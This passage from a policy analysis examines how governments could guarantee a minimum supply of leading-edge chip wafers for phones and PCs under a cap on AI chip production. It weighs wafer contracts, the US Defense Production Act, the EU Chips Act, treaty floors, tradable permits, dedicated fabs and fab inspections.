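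On similar terms, the 907,000 wafers in the low estimate would cost $18 billion a year at $20,000 each, with $4.5–5.4 billion due in advance. The actual cost would be higher because N2 wafers cost more than $20,000. Wafers for the Android phones would require only $1.3–1.6 billion in advance for each year of supply. Qualcomm and MediaTek could afford that together, since Qualcomm's chip division alone earns more than that before tax in a quarter.

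Small device makers get much less from the contracts they can sign. Framework, an American laptop maker, orders memory without knowing the final price, delivery date or quantity, and it can't cancel those orders, according to CNA's *Smaller phone and laptop makers dig in for years of memory scarcity*. These orders commit only the buyer. Framework and the Dutch phone maker Fairphone also buy finished processors rather than wafers, so a contract at TSMC would help them only if their chip suppliers passed the benefit on.

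A wafer contract protects only the buyer that signs it, so it wouldn't reserve capacity for consumer chips in general. AI companies can sign the same contracts, and Nvidia's N3 orders are reportedly binding already. Qualcomm could use its reserved wafers for the data-centre chips it now sells to Amazon, unless its contract specified which product they were for. Contracts also offer little protection against a production cap, because TSMC could probably argue that the law prevented it from delivering.

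### What priority orders can reach

The United States and the European Union each have a law that lets officials move one customer's order ahead of another's. Neither law covers ordinary consumer goods or gives officials authority over a fab in Taiwan.

The American law is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them first when national defence needs it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't meet its defence needs without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship". The test takes account of civilian buyers, but the order still serves the government's contracts, so a shortage of iPhones wouldn't qualify.

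Presidents have read "national defence" broadly. Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reported that President Trump declared oil production and refining essential to it in October 2026. He was using the Act to finance projects, though, not to reorder deliveries. A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April would let the president use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency.

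The Act gives the president power over domestic industry, so an order could plausibly reach TSMC's fabs in Arizona but not those in Tainan. Kundojjala and colleagues wrote in January that Arizona made less than 5% of TSMC's leading-edge output. If TSMC makes 4.4 million N3 and N5 wafers a year, as assumed earlier, Arizona's share is under 220,000, less than a quarter of the low estimate for the floor. Arizona also won't make wafers on a node suited to flagship phones until its second fab opens in 2027.

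Even this limited power may not last. Most of the Act's authorities lapsed on 30 September 2025 (Ramish, Prince and Amorosi, *Defense Production Act Lapse*, 2025), and Congress later revived them. A stopgap funding bill moved their next expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The president signed it in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

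The European power is in Article 26 of the Chips Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1781* (2023). In June 2026 the European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) proposed a replacement, which still needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states. Freshfields' *When Chips Run Short* (2026), a law firm's guide to the proposal, sets out the steps:

1. The Commission must find "concrete and reliable evidence" of a semiconductor crisis. The shortage has to be serious enough to stop the supply or repair of essential products in critical sectors.
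2. The member states, voting in the Council by qualified majority, activate the crisis stage for up to 12 months, which they can extend.
3. The Commission can then order a company to put certain chips first. It can do this only to companies that hold a special status under the Act or accepted the duty in return for public money.
4. A company that refuses can pay up to 1.5% of its daily turnover for each working day of delay. One that complies isn't liable to the customers it keeps waiting.

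The critical sectors include energy, transport, health, defence and digital infrastructure. Consumer phones and PCs aren't among them, so their makers would have to wait. Digital infrastructure might well include data centres, in which case a European order could put AI chips ahead of phone chips. The Commission also couldn't order a European fab to make N3 chips on a line built for an older process, because it can't demand what a company is technically unable to do.

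The law firm Freshfields thinks that a severe disruption at the dominant maker of leading-edge chips could count as a crisis. Even then, the European Commission couldn't order TSMC's Taiwanese fabs to serve Europe first. It could buy chips jointly for member states, as it bought vaccines during the pandemic, but only for critical sectors and without priority over TSMC's other customers. Only Taiwan's government could issue an order that binds TSMC's fabs in Tainan.

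### What governments did about the 2026 shortage

The 2026 memory shortage gave governments a reason to protect consumer supply. In June, an industry coalition asked the Trump administration for urgent action, warning that AI data centres' use of memory could raise prices in the car, medical and telecommunications industries (Uko, 2026, *Industry coalition urges Trump administration to take urgent action*). SEMI, a chip industry group, then wrote to senior officials arguing that steering prices or capacity would make the shortage worse. It wanted long-term supply contracts, tax breaks for American production and tax credits for people buying phones and laptops (Constantin, 2026, *Chip industry warns US against memory market meddling*). SEMI has an interest in opposing controls on prices or capacity, since memory makers have earned exceptional profits from the shortage.

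Tax credits would help shoppers pay higher prices but wouldn't add any chips. If supply is fixed, buyers would probably bid prices up further, and some of the credit would end up with memory makers.

When the US government introduced tariffs on some imported chips in January, it exempted chips for both consumer electronics and data centres, according to Mint's *America is behind on memory chips*. Later in the year it was preparing to widen the tariffs, which could raise costs for both consumer and AI buyers.

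Apple asked to use memory from two Chinese companies, CXMT and YMTC, in products sold outside the United States. This would have added supply, and Apple said it could also lower prices for Americans. Micron lobbied against the plan, arguing that Chinese competition could destroy the American memory industry. Hindustan Times' *Trump caught between Apple and Micron in fight over Chinese chips* described the administration as torn between lower prices and more domestic production. A similar proposal could not relieve a shortage of N3 wafers, because China has no equivalent supplier. None of these measures would have set aside memory or wafers for consumer devices.

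### A floor in a treaty or law

A treaty that caps all leading-edge wafers could reserve a minimum for non-AI chips. In Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, the obvious body to set that minimum would be the US–Chinese council that can limit AI chip production, but the council acts only by consensus. If the two governments couldn't agree on a new minimum, the old one would stay in place, even after phones had moved from N3 to N2.

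Setting the floor by formula would reduce the need for yearly negotiations. The floor could follow average phone and PC shipments over, say, the previous five years, adjusted for the nodes that new models use. If it followed only the previous year's shipments, a floor based on 2026, when the memory shortage reduced shipments, would keep supply low during the recovery.

Taiwan would then have to require TSMC to meet the floor, and South Korea and the United States would have to do the same for Samsung, Intel and TSMC's Arizona fabs. The rules would need to cover price as well as quantity. Otherwise TSMC could offer 605,000 N3 wafers at a price only Apple would pay, then sell the leftover wafers to AI companies because nobody else wanted them. Requiring that non-AI customers pay no more than AI customers for the same process would prevent most of this.

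Regulators could enforce the floor by adjusting the next year's allowance. If TSMC started only 550,000 consumer wafers against a floor of 605,000, and customers had asked for the full 605,000, its AI allowance would fall by 55,000 wafers the following year. That would remove the gain from breaking the rule, but phone makers would still have lost sales in the year of the shortfall.

The definition of a non-AI chip would be the hardest part to write. The draft defines AI chips as those designed primarily for AI, plus hardware that companies could effectively repurpose for it. Gaming graphics cards might fall under the second part and lose the protection of the floor, although they would probably be the first products to run short. Scher and colleagues admit that no "bright line" separates AI chips from others. They avoid the problem by regulating clusters above a certain total computing power,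 whatever chips they contain. That doesn't work for a floor, because TSMC has to classify a wafer months before anyone connects its chips to a cluster.

A list of approved products would be more practical. Designers would register each phone, PC or console processor before production, and the regulator would decide whether it qualified. Companies would argue over some server CPUs and graphics cards, but rarely over phone processors.

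### Tradable permits in two pools

Governments could also issue permits, and TSMC would hand one in for each wafer it started. Each node would have its own permits, with one pool for AI chips and another for all other chips. A phone chip company with weak sales could sell its spare permits to a PC chip company, so the regulator wouldn't have to work out who needed them most.

If the pools were merged, AI companies would probably buy many of the consumer permits. On the earlier figures, a wafer earns about $13,000 in gross profit when used for cheaper phones' chips, about $38,000 for gaming graphics chips, and at least $179,000 for Rubin GPUs. Consumer chip makers would gain by selling a permit for more than the profit they would make from using it, and AI companies could pay them much more than that. The regulator could safely let AI companies sell permits to consumer companies.

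Cheaper phones could lose out even within the consumer pool. Suppose the pool held enough permits for iPhones and laptops but not for graphics cards. A permit would then cost at least $38,000, since graphics card makers would buy at any lower price. That would add about $66 to the cost of each phone processor, more than the maker of a $222 phone could absorb. A guaranteed minimum supply of wafers at TSMC's usual prices would be cheaper for these buyers, but someone would then have to ration the wafers.

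Separate pools also create a reason to cheat. If an AI permit cost $179,000 and a consumer permit $38,000, a company that passed off 1,000 wafers of AI chips as consumer chips would save about $141 million. The fraud would become more valuable as the limit on AI wafers tightened.

### Fabs and lines set aside for other chips

A fab that made only non-AI chips would be the simplest to inspect, because any accelerator wafer on its lines would break the rules. Scher and colleagues' draft lets monitoring end after inspectors oversee a plant's conversion to other work. That seems too lenient for an N3 fab, which could return to making accelerators within months, so inspectors would need to keep visiting.

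New fabs couldn't supply enough wafers soon. The low estimate of 907,000 wafers a year is about 76,000 a month, or five times the planned N3 capacity of TSMC's second Japanese fab. New fabs would take three to five years to reach full output, and by then the newest phones would use another node. Wafers from these fabs would also count toward a total cap unless the rules exempted them.

TSMC could dedicate existing lines to consumer chips instead, but it would lose flexibility. Kundojjala and colleagues describe Fab 18 in Tainan as essentially Apple's, since it makes the recent A-series and M-series chips. Yet it served 45 customers in 2025, up from 4 in 2020. Separating these customers' work would leave some lines idle whenever phone orders fell, and could stop TSMC from sending N3 layers to whichever fab had room.

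Dedicated lines are also a risk for TSMC, because the customer can leave, as Apple partly did after the 20 nm build-out. Governments could compensate TSMC for that risk, but the Defense Production Act's fund is far too small. Congress limits the fund's unspent balance to $750 million. The 2026 bill would raise the limit to $2 billion, about a thirtieth of what TSMC plans to invest in 2026.

### What inspectors could check inside a fab

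TSMC holds the masks for every design it makes and records each batch as it moves through the fab. An inspector could compare the number of wafers started for each registered product with the floor or the permits. Inspectors could also use the masks to identify large dies and the circuits that connect a chip to HBM. A company couldn't use a phone processor's slot for an accelerator without loading different masks, and inspectors would have months to find the wafers before they were finished.

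Arms control treaties offer some precedent for inspecting fabs. For thirteen years, a 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections at former missile factories, where inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving the site. Scher and colleagues note that chips are harder to check because their appearance reveals little about what they do. Inspectors would need to see the designs, and a leak could expose competitors' trade secrets. Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include tracking chip production but only three include fab inspections.

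Inspectors would also have to visit packaging plants, because a designer can build an accelerator from several small dies that each look ordinary. The combination becomes clear only when a packager joins them to HBM.

Fab records don't show how chips are used after sale. The switches that connect AI servers are fairly easy to identify from their design, but the same server CPU could run a bank's website or manage a rack of accelerators. Scher and Thiergart suggest sorting data-centre chips into AI and non-AI types, as US export controls do, but a CPU with both uses fits neither type. Regulators could use sales records to divide its wafers after the chips are sold. If a CPU used 40,000 wafers in a year and a quarter of the chips went into AI servers, 10,000 wafers would count as AI. Server makers know which machines contain accelerators, so they could report the split, and auditors could check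 a sample.

Reserved wafers might also go unused. A phone company could book its full share in case demand rose, then cancel, as Apple reportedly does with about a tenth of its orders. It could also stockpile chips to keep them from rivals. The usual remedy would be to release any slot that has no firm order three months before its start date, first to other non-AI customers and then to AI companies. That would leave TSMC enough time to fill the slot with another customer's finished design. The floor should apply to the whole year, not to each month, because phone orders rise before the autumn launches.

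The rules would also have to stop companies from selling reserved slots. TSMC would see any change of customer or product, so it could refuse the transfer. But it wouldn't see a private payment to a phone company for letting its slots lapse, so regulators would need the power to examine the companies' accounts.

### Three objections

A floor for consumer chips makes the limit on AI tighter if the reserved wafers count toward the cap. Supporters of a strict cap might object to exempting those wafers, because that would raise total output and keep more lines running that a government could turn to AI after leaving the agreement. At 6.4 Rubin GPUs per wafer, counting the supporting chips, the 907,000 wafers a year in the low estimate could supply about 5.8 million GPUs. But the country would also need packaging and HBM for them, so limits on those would remove much of the danger. Consumer chips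 themselves would still pose some risk. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether people could use consumer GPUs and CPUs to break an AI agreement.

A floor could also favour Apple and other established companies. Apple would account for 48% of the wafers in the low estimate and 61% in the high one. If regulators gave out free permits according to past purchases, Apple would receive 436,000 on the low estimate, worth about $17 billion a year at $38,000 each. Auctioning the permits would keep that money for the public but favour companies with high profits. A better compromise might be to reserve part of the floor for smaller chip designers and limit how much any one company can hold. Apple would still get the largest share because it sells so many iPhones.

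The last objection is that a floor is unnecessary if governments limit only accelerators. This is mostly right, because such a cap would free wafers for phones and PCs. A floor would then restrict AI companies only if their orders for CPUs and networking chips grew enough to take the freed wafers. Governments might still want to include a floor in the agreement from the start, because if they found companies evading the accelerator cap, they could tighten it into a total wafer cap within a few months, leaving phone makers little time to negotiate for protection.
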